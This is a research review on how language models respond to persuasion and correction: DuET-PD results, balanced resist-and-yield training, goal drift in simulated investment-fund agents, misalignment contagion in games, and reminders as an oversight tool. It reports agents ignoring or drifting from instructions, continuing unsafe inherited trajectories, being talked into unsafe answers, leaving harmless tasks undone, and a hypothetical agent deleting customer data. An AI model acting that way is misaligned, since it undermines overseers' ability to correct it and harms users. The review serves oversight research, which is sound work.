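In the debate experiments, the models wrote their own arguments, so nobody controlled how often those arguments favoured the right answer. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* with a test called DuET-PD. A program sends a model prewritten arguments for the right answer if its initial answer was wrong, and for a wrong answer if it was right. The procedure is the same for factual and safety questions, so the results can be compared directly. The test still measures only answers, since the model picks a letter and takes no action.

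The factual questions are 1,300 from MMLU-Pro, spread evenly over 13 subjects. The safety questions are 946 from SALAD-Bench, a collection about harmful requests. One asks how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and offers two ways of doing it and a suggestion to see a financial adviser instead. Only the last counts as right. Tan and colleagues set half of the questions aside for training, so the results below come from 650 factual and 472 safety questions. Each dialogue runs as follows:

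1. The model answers with a single letter, before any persuasion.
2. If the answer is right, the program starts a misleading dialogue, arguing for the wrong option that GPT-4o-mini judged most plausible. If it is wrong, the program starts a corrective dialogue, arguing for the right option.
3. The program states which option is "actually" correct and adds an argument. The model replies freely.
4. The program asks the original question again and records the letter. It leaves this check out of the dialogue history, so the check can't affect later turns.
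5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 twice more, with new arguments of the same type.

Every question goes through this seven times, once with each of six types of argument and once with the answer repeated without any argument. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the arguments, and the researchers edited fewer than 100 by hand, mostly misleading ones that models refused to write or wrote badly.

Step 4 is useful because a model can agree in conversation without changing its answer. Llama-3.1-8B got a history question wrong, and after the first corrective appeal it replied that the user was correct and named the right option. When the program asked the question again, the model chose a third option. It picked the right one only after the second appeal. An overseer that relied on the model's reply would have wrongly counted the first appeal as a success.

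### Safety answers were harder to move

The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right after three corrective turns (uptake) and the share of right answers that became wrong after three misleading turns.

| Model | Facts: wrong answers corrected | Facts: right answers lost | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
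| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.0% | 67.8% | 32.8% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 94.5% | 83.1% | 47.8% | 66.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 88.0% | 73.3% | 28.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.2% | 85.8% | 61.1% | 26.6% |
| Mean | 93.2% | 79.3% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

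GPT-4o resisted misleading arguments about facts better than any other model tested, but its accuracy still fell from 55.85% to 27.32%. By the paper's formula, the second figure is accuracy over all questions, including those GPT-4o got wrong at the start, although the paper describes it as the share of right answers that GPT-4o kept. That share was 48.9%.

On average, models were harder to correct and harder to mislead on safety questions than on factual ones. The success rate was 39 points lower for correction and 27 points lower for misleading persuasion, so raw selectivity fell from 13.9 points to 2.1. Results varied by model. Five of the seven open-weight models were easier to mislead than to correct on safety questions, while Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini were easier to correct, by 34 and 39 points.

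GPT-4o's low uptake of corrections on safety questions was measured on only about 70 questions, the ones it first got wrong. On some of these, its answer may have been defensible and the answer key debatable. The study also has no control in which a model reconsiders its answer without being given an argument, so part of every figure in the table may come from models changing their answers anyway.

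According to the break-even formula from the previous section, an overseer that argued indiscriminately for or against GPT-4o's answers would need to be right on about 43% of the factual questions, but about 73% of the safety questions, to do more good than harm. The safety threshold is higher because GPT-4o's initial accuracy was higher on those questions (85%).

Tan and colleagues found that newer open-weight models were easier to mislead on safety than their predecessors in all three families they compared. They suggest that preference training, in which developers train a model on judgements of which reply is better, may have made the models too agreeable. But the newer Qwen and Mistral models also accepted far more corrections, so they seem to have become more persuadable in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also give reason to doubt that preference training is the cause. In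 *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they measured sycophancy toward users at each stage of training in three open models, and found that it had reached at least 92% of its later level before preference training began.

### Which arguments worked

The first appeal had the largest effect, and later ones added less. The type of argument mattered surprisingly little.

| Type of appeal | GPT-4o models: corrected | GPT-4o models: misled | Open-weight models: corrected | Open-weight models: misled |
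|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, no argument | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Logic | 85.4% | 40.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Evidence | 85.8% | 40.9% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Authority (institutions) | 84.2% | 40.2% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Named experts | 82.0% | 38.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Hope and empathy | 79.6% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Fear and guilt | 80.9% | 34.7% | 81.2% | 65.9% |

These figures combine the factual and safety questions. In the open-weight models, no argument worked better than simply repeating the answer. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, evidence raised corrections by 7.7 points and harmful revisions by 8.7, so it made these two models easier to persuade without making them more selective.

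This is less discouraging for overseers than it looks, because the misleading appeals imitated evidence and the target, unlike most agents, could not look anything up. The appeals cited studies, agencies and experts as fluently for wrong answers as for right ones.

Emotional appeals were the most selective with open-weight models. They misled about ten points less often than repetition but corrected only three to five points less often. This may be because the misleading appeals were poorly written. One fear-based appeal meant to favour a fake identity warned about losing one's savings to someone with a fake identity. On the safety questions, 11.8% of GPT-4o-mini's misleading fear-based drafts failed to support the intended answer, the highest rate of any type, and the researchers had to replace them.

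All seven appeals name the desired answer, so a model can comply by copying its letter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in SycEval, another test of pushback, where only some objections name an answer. An overseer that writes "check which server you are on" doesn't name an answer, so the target can't comply by copying a letter.

Other studies find that the wording of an argument has a modest effect. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, 22.8% of right answers on a broad knowledge exam changed after four peers all gave the same wrong answer. Adding a one-line reason raised this to 24.9%, and expressing great certainty lowered it to 18.6%. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models with model-written arguments for wrong answers. Between 17.5% and 97.3% of answers changed, depending on the model,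 but the average hardly varied with the length of the argument. Which model received the argument mattered far more than which model wrote it. Telling a model that the argument was its own made every model change its answer more often, by 7.1 points on average. Since all the arguments were for wrong answers, these results measure gullibility and can't show selectivity.

### From safety answers to safe conduct

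A multiple-choice safety question tests whether a model can pick the safe option from a list, and whether an argument changes its pick. This matters because a model that can be persuaded to call fraud the correct answer is unlikely to judge its own plans reliably. But an agent at work has to notice the hazard, think of a safe alternative without being given a list, and give up or delay part of its task to take it. The safe options in SALAD-Bench can also be easy to spot from their tone, with openings such as "Instead, consider" or "Do not".

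Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, measured the gap between how models judge an action and whether they choose it. They wrote 300 pairs of agent situations that differed in only one fact, such as whether a policy permitted an upload. Six models either judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, or continued the task and chose the next step themselves. In all six, the fact influenced the choice of action less than it influenced the verdict. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but chose the unsafe action 98.3% of the time when left to continue. Qwen3.8-27B, the best-performing model on this measure, had a smaller but still large gap. The fact changed its verdicts by 73 points and its actions by 42.

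If a corrective message works like one of these facts, a model's answers on a safety quiz will overstate how much the message changes its behaviour, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues also found that presenting the next step as a checkpoint, with cues that the model should only make a decision, increased the influence of the safety fact in every model, by 8 to 29 points. An overseer's message that asks the target for a decision about a specific command may therefore work better than one that supplies the same information and lets the target carry on. The study recorded only the first response, before any tool ran, so it doesn't show what the models would have done later in the task.

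The gap also appears in the newest models. *SayDo* (2026) compared single-turn choices with closed-loop robot control, where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. When the scene offered a safe way to finish the task, models acted unsafely in 8% of single-turn episodes and 25% of closed-loop ones. When it didn't, the figures were 18% and 40%. SALAD-Bench questions resemble the first, easier case because they always include a safe option, though that option is often to refuse the request.

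According to *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents often know about a risk in general but miss it in a particular case, or recognise it there and still act unsafely. Several of the benchmarks covered in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also report agents acting unsafely despite recognising the risk. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 passed 18.3% of the tests of safe execution without safety guidelines in its prompt and 55.2% with them. GPT-4 passed 18.6% without the guidelines and 49.1% with them. However, those guidelines were there from the start, whereas an overseer usually has to change a course that the target has already chosen.

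### Training a model to resist and to yield

Tan and colleagues first tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more selective with a system prompt that told it to accept correct information and resist the rest. This did almost nothing on factual questions. They then turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same text, one marked as better. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

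loss = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

where w is the better response, l the worse one, p the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1 here, controls how strongly the method holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the model comes to favour w over l more than the original did.

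The researchers built the pairs from Llama's own dialogues on the training questions:

1. For each misleading appeal, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply that politely refuted it. For each corrective appeal, it wrote one that accepted the correction and explained why.
2. One pair marked the ideal reply as better than Llama's original reply.
3. A second pair, placed after the ideal reply, marked the right letter as better than a wrong one.
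4. A further pair for each question rewarded the right answer before any persuasion.

The full set has 48,332 pairs, of which 24,486 teach resistance and 22,722 teach yielding. Tan and colleagues call training on the full set Holistic DPO. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model without the yielding pairs.

In the resist-only data, every appeal is misleading and the better response is always to keep the current answer, so a model can satisfy every pair by ignoring the user's arguments. The yielding pairs add cases where the user is right, so the model needs some way to tell good corrections from bad ones.

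| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Facts: corrected | Facts: lost | Safety: corrected | Safety: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| With cautious prompt | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist-only, all data | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic, all data | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the questions | 92.3% | 72.1% | 64.8% | 13.6% |
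| Holistic, a fifth of the questions | 96.5% | 84.3% | 86.4% | 24.6% |

Resist-only training on all the data produced a model that could hardly be misled or corrected. On safety questions, it accepted about one valid correction in eighty. Holistic DPO kept the original model's rate of accepting valid corrections on these questions almost unchanged, while cutting harmful revisions from 94.2% to 14.0%. Accuracy after misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, partly because first answers improved, with accuracy before persuasion rising from 72% to 89%. With the original first answers and the new resistance, accuracy after misleading persuasion would have been about 62%.

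The benefit on factual questions was much smaller. The trained model still lost 73.5% of its right answers and accepted corrections about nine percentage points less often. One likely reason is that on safety questions a good correction always favours the safe option, so a model can become selective by learning to prefer safe options in general. That preference doesn't help on factual questions, where a model without the right answer has no way to distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

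The same shortcut could make a model overcautious, and DuET-PD would not detect this because its safe option is always the right one. Overcaution is a problem in deployed systems. In *SayDo*, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left 20% and 28% of harmless closed-loop tasks uncompleted, compared with 9% to 12% for four other models.

The last two rows of the table complicate the case for training in both directions. Resist-only training on a fifth of the questions, with roughly a ninth as many pairs, did about as well as Holistic DPO on all of them, with slightly better results on facts and somewhat lower uptake on safety. When the researchers doubled the resist-only data, uptake on safety fell from 64.8% to 10.4%. So a little resistance training can leave a model open to correction, but a developer would have to stop at the right point. Adding yielding pairs makes overshooting much less severe but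 doesn't remove the trade-off entirely, since more Holistic data also lowered uptake on safety, from 86.4% to 70.3%.

### Dialogue trees and who speaks first

Training models both to resist and to accept persuasion predates DuET-PD. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) introduced it as Persuasion-Balanced Training in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, using trivia questions. Their method identifies good replies based on how conversations turn out, whereas Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the ideal replies.

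Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first answer a question independently. They then take turns, and at each turn a model writes several alternative replies. A model in the role of persuader argues from logic, emotion or credibility, while the model it addresses writes one stubborn reply and one agreeable reply. Each alternative starts a new branch, which ends when the two agree or after four turns. The result is a tree of possible conversations, and the method scores each reply y in it by

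s(y) = correct(y) + sum of s over the replies that directly follow y

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, a reply that defends a right answer scores 3, one point for itself and two for right answers further down its branch. The alternative that gives in scores 0. These two replies form a preference pair, with the defence marked as better. If the model started with a wrong answer, giving in would usually score higher. The researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, trained the models to imitate the better replies, then applied DPO.

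The test used new trivia dialogues, half with a misleading argument and half with a correction. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-70B, which was trained on conversations between the two much smaller models.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

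Balanced training improved both and removed the effect of being asked "Are you sure?", which had cut the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. The training had worse side effects on the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before any challenge fell from 61.6% to 54.7%, and Mistral-7B accepted corrections about six points less often.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the trained 8B model decided when to switch answers. A simple statistical model predicted its decisions with 96% accuracy from the probabilities the 8B model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either side sounded had no significant effect. Training had apparently taught the model to compare the two answers and adopt the more plausible one. That works for trivia, but it may work less well for safety questions when a true correction sounds unlikely. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues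 warn that resistance to persuasion could make a model harder to control.

Their most practical finding for overseers is that the order of speaking affects accuracy. When the untrained 70B model discussed trivia with the 8B model, the pair's final accuracy was about 75% if the 8B model spoke first and about 69% if the 70B model did. Both models gave their first answers independently, so the one that spoke first was also the first to respond to the other's argument, and therefore the first to be influenced. A target agent normally presents its plan before the overseer comments, so it too would be influenced first. This helps if the overseer is the better judge, but a smaller, cheaper overseer may make a more capable target less accurate. Balanced training of the 70B model shrank the gap to about two points, and a similar gap on commonsense questions fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

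### The trade-off in newer models

No published study seems to have tested Holistic DPO or Persuasion-Balanced Training on a model released in 2026. The problem they address persists, at least in open-weight models. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student work on engineering problems, along with a question from the student insisting that the work was wrong. Three recent open-weight models rejected the correct work on 34.6% of the problems they had solved themselves. The rate ranged from 20.0% for MiniMax-M3 to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

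Prompts don't seem to be a substitute for training. *Conformity Mitigations* tested a prompt meant to make models selective, which told them to change their answer only for a reason they could name. Across 23 open-weight models, the prompt led them to keep 4.9 points more of their right answers but accept 10.7 points fewer corrections. Tan and colleagues' cautious prompt improved both results on safety questions, but it was tested on only one model, and a model can often judge the options on such questions by their content.

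Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tried to suppress harmful revisions by altering a model's internal activity while it ran. In Qwen3-4B, this cut harmful revisions from 6.1% of right answers to zero, but it also cut corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning in that experiment. With a bare challenge, when Lee raised the reply limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the same model corrected 43.2% of its errors instead of 12.3%, while the share of right answers it lost rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%.

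In DuET-PD, models could reply at length, but nothing prompted them to reason before choosing a letter, and Llama sometimes replied in a single short sentence. More reasoning might have made them more selective, though it probably wouldn't help equally in every subject. In *Conformity Mitigations*, reasoning before answering improved both resistance and acceptance in subjects such as maths and physics, where a model can work out the answer, but improved neither in subjects that depend on recall. Even with room to reason, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

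## Whether reminders keep an agent to its goal

The persuasion tests described so far lasted only a few turns, but an agent may work for hundreds of steps after a correction. Over that many steps, it may gradually depart from the goal in its instructions, which is called goal drift. The usual remedy is a reminder, a message that restates the goal or a rule. Unlike an argument, a reminder need not add any fact or reason. It repeats an instruction already in the context so that the instruction appears closer to the model's next output.

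Reminding an agent of its instruction should work if the agent drifted because the instruction was too far back in its context, but less well if it drifted because everything since the instruction favours different behaviour. Experiments with a simulated investment fund, which measure what the agent does, can partly separate these two causes.

### A simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put a model in charge of a fund's portfolio. The system prompt gave it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, representing one quarter, the agent received a budget, looked up forecasts and emissions, and traded shares with simulated tools. One group of stocks was good for profits and the other for lowering emissions, so money spent on one goal could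 not be spent on the other.

The researchers tried to pull the agent off course in two ways. Under adversarial pressure, they sent it news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors, but never told it to change its goal. In goal switching, they used the system prompt to tell the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a means to an end, and return to its main goal once the fund reached a certain target. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund reached that target.

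Drift through action is the share of the budget the agent put into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the agent puts 80% into low-emission stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. Drift through inaction compares how much of the wrong stock the agent still holds at the end. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure had a large effect on the four models tested, all from 2024. Drift through action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added a passage that began "Remember: your one and only goal is to maximize profits" (or the equivalent for emissions). The passage was a kind of reminder, but the agents had it from the start, before they had done anything wrong.

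The same emphatic wording did not protect most agents in goal switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost completely to its main goal even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An agent's latest purchases can therefore suggest that it has accepted a correction while most of the fund's money is still invested for the wrong goal.

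In one test of why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the history before the switch with a single message of the same length that repeated one token over and over. The system prompt was just as far back in the context, but the agent had no record of pursuing the other goal. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own messages and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random strings in the context, because agents tended to continue the pattern instead of using their tools to trade, which is not quite the same as adopting a rival goal. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected here, but most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers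 treat the result as suggestive.

The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude drifted somewhat when it continued one by GPT-4o mini, though it had not drifted after its own histories of the same length. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but together the tests suggest that drift depends more on the content of the history than on its length. This makes reminders less promising, because a bare reminder is only sure to shorten the distance to an instruction.

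### Continuing a drifted run

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading task with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They tested Claude and Gemini with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

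The researchers scored drift from the current portfolio, using

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't and T the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks. A portfolio with 8 million in the right stocks and 2 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues had counted purchases cumulatively, so an early lapse stayed in the score. Here an agent that corrects its portfolio can return to zero, which makes the measure better suited to studying recovery.

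Menon and colleagues then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten steps. The system prompt still set the goal of maximising profits. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted when started fresh, continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. Results for most models varied a lot between runs, so small differences in context seem to matter.

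Goal switching gave a similar result. GPT-4o-mini completed 32 steps on the temporary goal of low emissions, and another ten after it should have returned to profits, before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the stocks they had inherited. In a similar run that Qwen3-235B handled from the start, it called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders or signals from the system". The system prompt already included an instruction to use all available funds for the current goal.

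That example suggests that a reminder should name the action and not just the goal. In a separate comparison, Menon and colleagues added one sentence to the system prompt, stating that the budget included existing investments that could be sold. GPT-5-mini had struggled to recover fully from GPT-4o-mini's run without this sentence, and did so consistently with it. The other models improved slightly or not at all. Some apparent drift is therefore a misunderstanding that clearer instructions can fix, and in such cases an overseer should say exactly what needs to be undone. (*Wink* (2026) describes a supervising system for coding agents that offers guidance based on the fault it has detected.)

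Inherited drift varies by task. In a second simulation, the agent ordered patients in an emergency room queue and was told to put insured patients first, while news reports and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over a drifted queue from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift afterwards. The researchers think this differs from the earlier result mainly because reordering a queue is simpler than rebuilding a portfolio. Goal drift is also not the same as unsafe behaviour, since an agent that drifted here was treating the sickest patients first, which most people would prefer to its instructions.

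Agents can also continue unsafe behaviour that has already begun. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that four models, including some from 2026, carried out prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks but in 40% to 95% when they resumed a trajectory that was already unsafe.

In tests like these, the history usually comes from another model, and the target model may notice. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier replies and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that argued against its own preferences, depending on how the researchers made them, and never denied writing a reply that was its own. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. An agent may therefore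 depart from another model's history more easily than from its own. If so, takeover tests understate how hard it is to reverse natural drift.

### A goal that changes without notice

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. A model traded for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profits, then for ten more after the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Throughout, emails and news articles pushed against its current goal. The researchers counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 in the last ten steps. Models nearly always followed one goal or the other completely.

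The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched away from maximising profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on. The thinking version of Claude usually switched, and in one transcript it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

This line is revealing because it was false. The model had followed its instructions for 15 quarters before the researchers replaced them at the top of the context, without sending a message about the change. The context then contained an instruction to aim for low emissions, followed by a long record of buying oil stocks, with no explanation of the mismatch.

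The failures of Qwen and Claude show that a model can follow the pattern of its own earlier actions instead of a correct and perfectly clear instruction at the top of the context. They don't show that an open correction from an overseer would fail. Such a message should have a better chance of working because it comes at the end of the context, is openly a correction, and can point out that the recent trades conflict with the goal.

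In another test, the researchers gave each model the profit goal in the system prompt, then immediately told it in a user message to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had failed to act on the silent edit, mostly followed the user's message. So a visible instruction may work on a model when a silent edit doesn't, although in this test the instruction came before the agent had any history of acting against it.

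How often a model followed the system prompt over the user poorly predicted whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user instead, but they readily adopted the rewritten system prompt. An overseer can't assume a model will be easy to bring back to its goal just because it follows the system prompt over the user.

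### Repeating the system prompt

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the system prompt, the simplest fix if agents lose track of it, often backfired. The models played games between questionnaires, but the study measured their answers rather than their conduct.

The games were three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In each, players do well if they all cooperate, but cooperating is risky when another player might defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate with each other get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each game had five rounds. In each round, the players chatted briefly, then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

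A system prompt gave each player one of three personas. The default persona was "a competitive game player" told to read the instructions and use the right format. The benevolent persona also valued honesty and the well-being of others, while the malicious persona was told to win by any means, lying if necessary. In some games all three players had the default persona, and in others each had a different one. The researchers tracked only a default player, which answered yes-or-no questions about its character before and after the game. A trait's score is the share of answers that fit it.

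They call the spread of bad tendencies from one model to another *misalignment contagion*. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in four anti-social traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, belief that the ends justify the means, and willingness to manipulate people). A positive number means the default player became more anti-social. The last two columns also come from games with mixed personas, but in these the default player received an added message before each of its turns.

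| Model | All default players | Mixed personas | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt repeated plus trait statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more anti-social even when no player was malicious, so some of the change came from competitive play rather than contagion. The extra change in mixed games better measures the malicious player's effect. It was large for Llama (24.5 points), moderate for DeepSeek (9.3) and very small for the other two. Qwen's anti-social scores fell after both kinds of game.

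Repeating the system prompt raised the anti-social average in all four models, though by less than a point for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's anti-social traits fell without the repeated prompt and rose with it. Friendly traits also declined further. In mixed games, Llama's agreeableness fell by 32 points without any added message and by 46 with the repeated prompt, while DeepSeek's fell by 15 and 29. The anti-social averages were one to five points lower when the prompt appeared before about half of the turns instead of all of them.

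#### Why repetition backfired

Chang and colleagues argue that a model gives less weight to its system prompt as a conversation gets longer, an effect known as attention decay, so the prompt has less influence just as competition intensifies. They also argue that repeating the prompt doesn't solve this, because much of a model's good behaviour comes from tendencies the prompt never mentions, such as being agreeable.

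The second part is plausible, but attention decay seems an unlikely cause here. The conversations averaged only about 1,200 to 1,850 tokens by the last turn, while some of the trading agents kept to their goal over tens of thousands. If attention to the prompt had decayed, repeating the prompt should also have restored its effect.

The reminder may have worked as written. The repeated text described the model as a competitive game player and didn't mention cooperation or honesty, so reading it before every turn may have made the model more competitive. If so, a reminder strengthens whatever it contains, which may not be what its author cares about. An overseer that keeps repeating "finish the migration tonight" to a coding agent could make the agent more likely to take a dangerous shortcut, such as deleting customer data, even if everyone involved assumes it shouldn't. A repeated safety rule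 might do much better, but the study didn't include one.

#### Steering with implicit traits

The researchers' alternative spells out the good tendencies that the system prompt leaves out:

1. Before the game, the model answers the questionnaire.
2. Any trait on which it scores above 85% counts as a core trait. For the default players these were mostly friendly ones, such as agreeableness and a wish to cooperate.
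3. During the game, a system message repeats the original prompt and adds randomly chosen statements that express core traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect."

The added statements more than offset the harm from repetition. Compared with mixed games without any added message, the anti-social average was about 25 points lower for DeepSeek and Llama and 9 points lower for Qwen. Llama's agreeableness fell by only 6 points and DeepSeek's didn't change. The benefit was smaller when messages came before only half of the turns, with Llama's anti-social average rising by 20.8 points instead of 10.0.

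One weakness is that the statements came from the same collection as the test questions. A model that has just read that it values kindness will naturally give that answer when asked. This can't fully explain the improvement, because anti-social scores improved too and none of the statements came from anti-social traits, but a model could still infer the expected answers to those questions. Win rates give only indirect evidence about conduct. In three models, the default player won more often with trait statements than with the repeated prompt, so the statements didn't generally make it easier to exploit, though in gpt-oss-120b its win rate fell from 41% to 20%.

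The method also relies on the model already having good tendencies. It can remind a model of what it was like before the game, but if training has given the model bad tendencies, an accurate list of its core traits would reinforce them.

### Reminders in milder tasks

Reminders seem to help more when an agent is under little pressure to abandon its goal. In *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), three open-weight models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations with a service agent. In some runs, the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile. Average ratings were about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher with reminders, at 3.3–3.4 compared with 2.7–2.9 without them.

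The researchers also measured how far each model's next-token predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for ideal behaviour. Reminders reduced this difference by 6% to 12%. In most models it dropped immediately after a reminder, though in some cases it grew again in later turns.

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit, and that reminders lower that level. To estimate it, they fitted the equation

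D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

where D(t) is the difference from GPT-4.1 at turn t. The level at which drift stops changing on average is −a/b. In an eight-turn writing task, where a user made requests that increasingly conflicted with the original format, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

These estimates are fragile. The equation settles at a stable level only if b lies between −2 and 0, but for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders b was −2.4, which, taken literally, describes ever larger swings. For the 70B model b was close to −1, which means that drift at one turn predicted almost nothing about drift at the next. We would expect this if each reply varied independently around an average, with no build-up for a reminder to reverse. The ratings are better evidence that reminders help somewhat, but they come from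 mild, low-stakes tasks.

### When the pressure eases

A study of long conversations suggests that removing the source of pressure may not be enough once a model has started to give in. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open-weight models talk to a simulated user with a harmful aim, while a separate classifier labelled each message safe or unsafe. The study measured written replies, not actions.

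The models' first replies were safe in 85% to 100% of cases, but after about 50 exchanges only 15% to 44% were. The user's messages generally became safer as the conversations went on, and from roughly the fifteenth to twentieth exchange, about half or more of them counted as safe for much of the remaining time. Even so, the target's replies kept getting less safe.

Salmani and Lewis suggest that the target's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely, which fits the evidence from the trading task. They also warn that a message can look harmless to a classifier and still serve a harmful aim, so the pressure may have eased less than the labels indicate. Nobody in these conversations restated the rule that the target was breaking, so the study can't show whether a reminder would have helped.

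### A reminder or a fresh context

A drifted agent, then, often already has the right instruction and may even be able to state it. A reminder has to overcome the record of the agent's own actions against that instruction, and sometimes the results of those actions, such as a portfolio full of the wrong shares. Restating the goal addresses neither. A better message would identify the actions that conflicted with the goal, specify what to reverse and request an immediate decision on it, though the old record would remain in the context.

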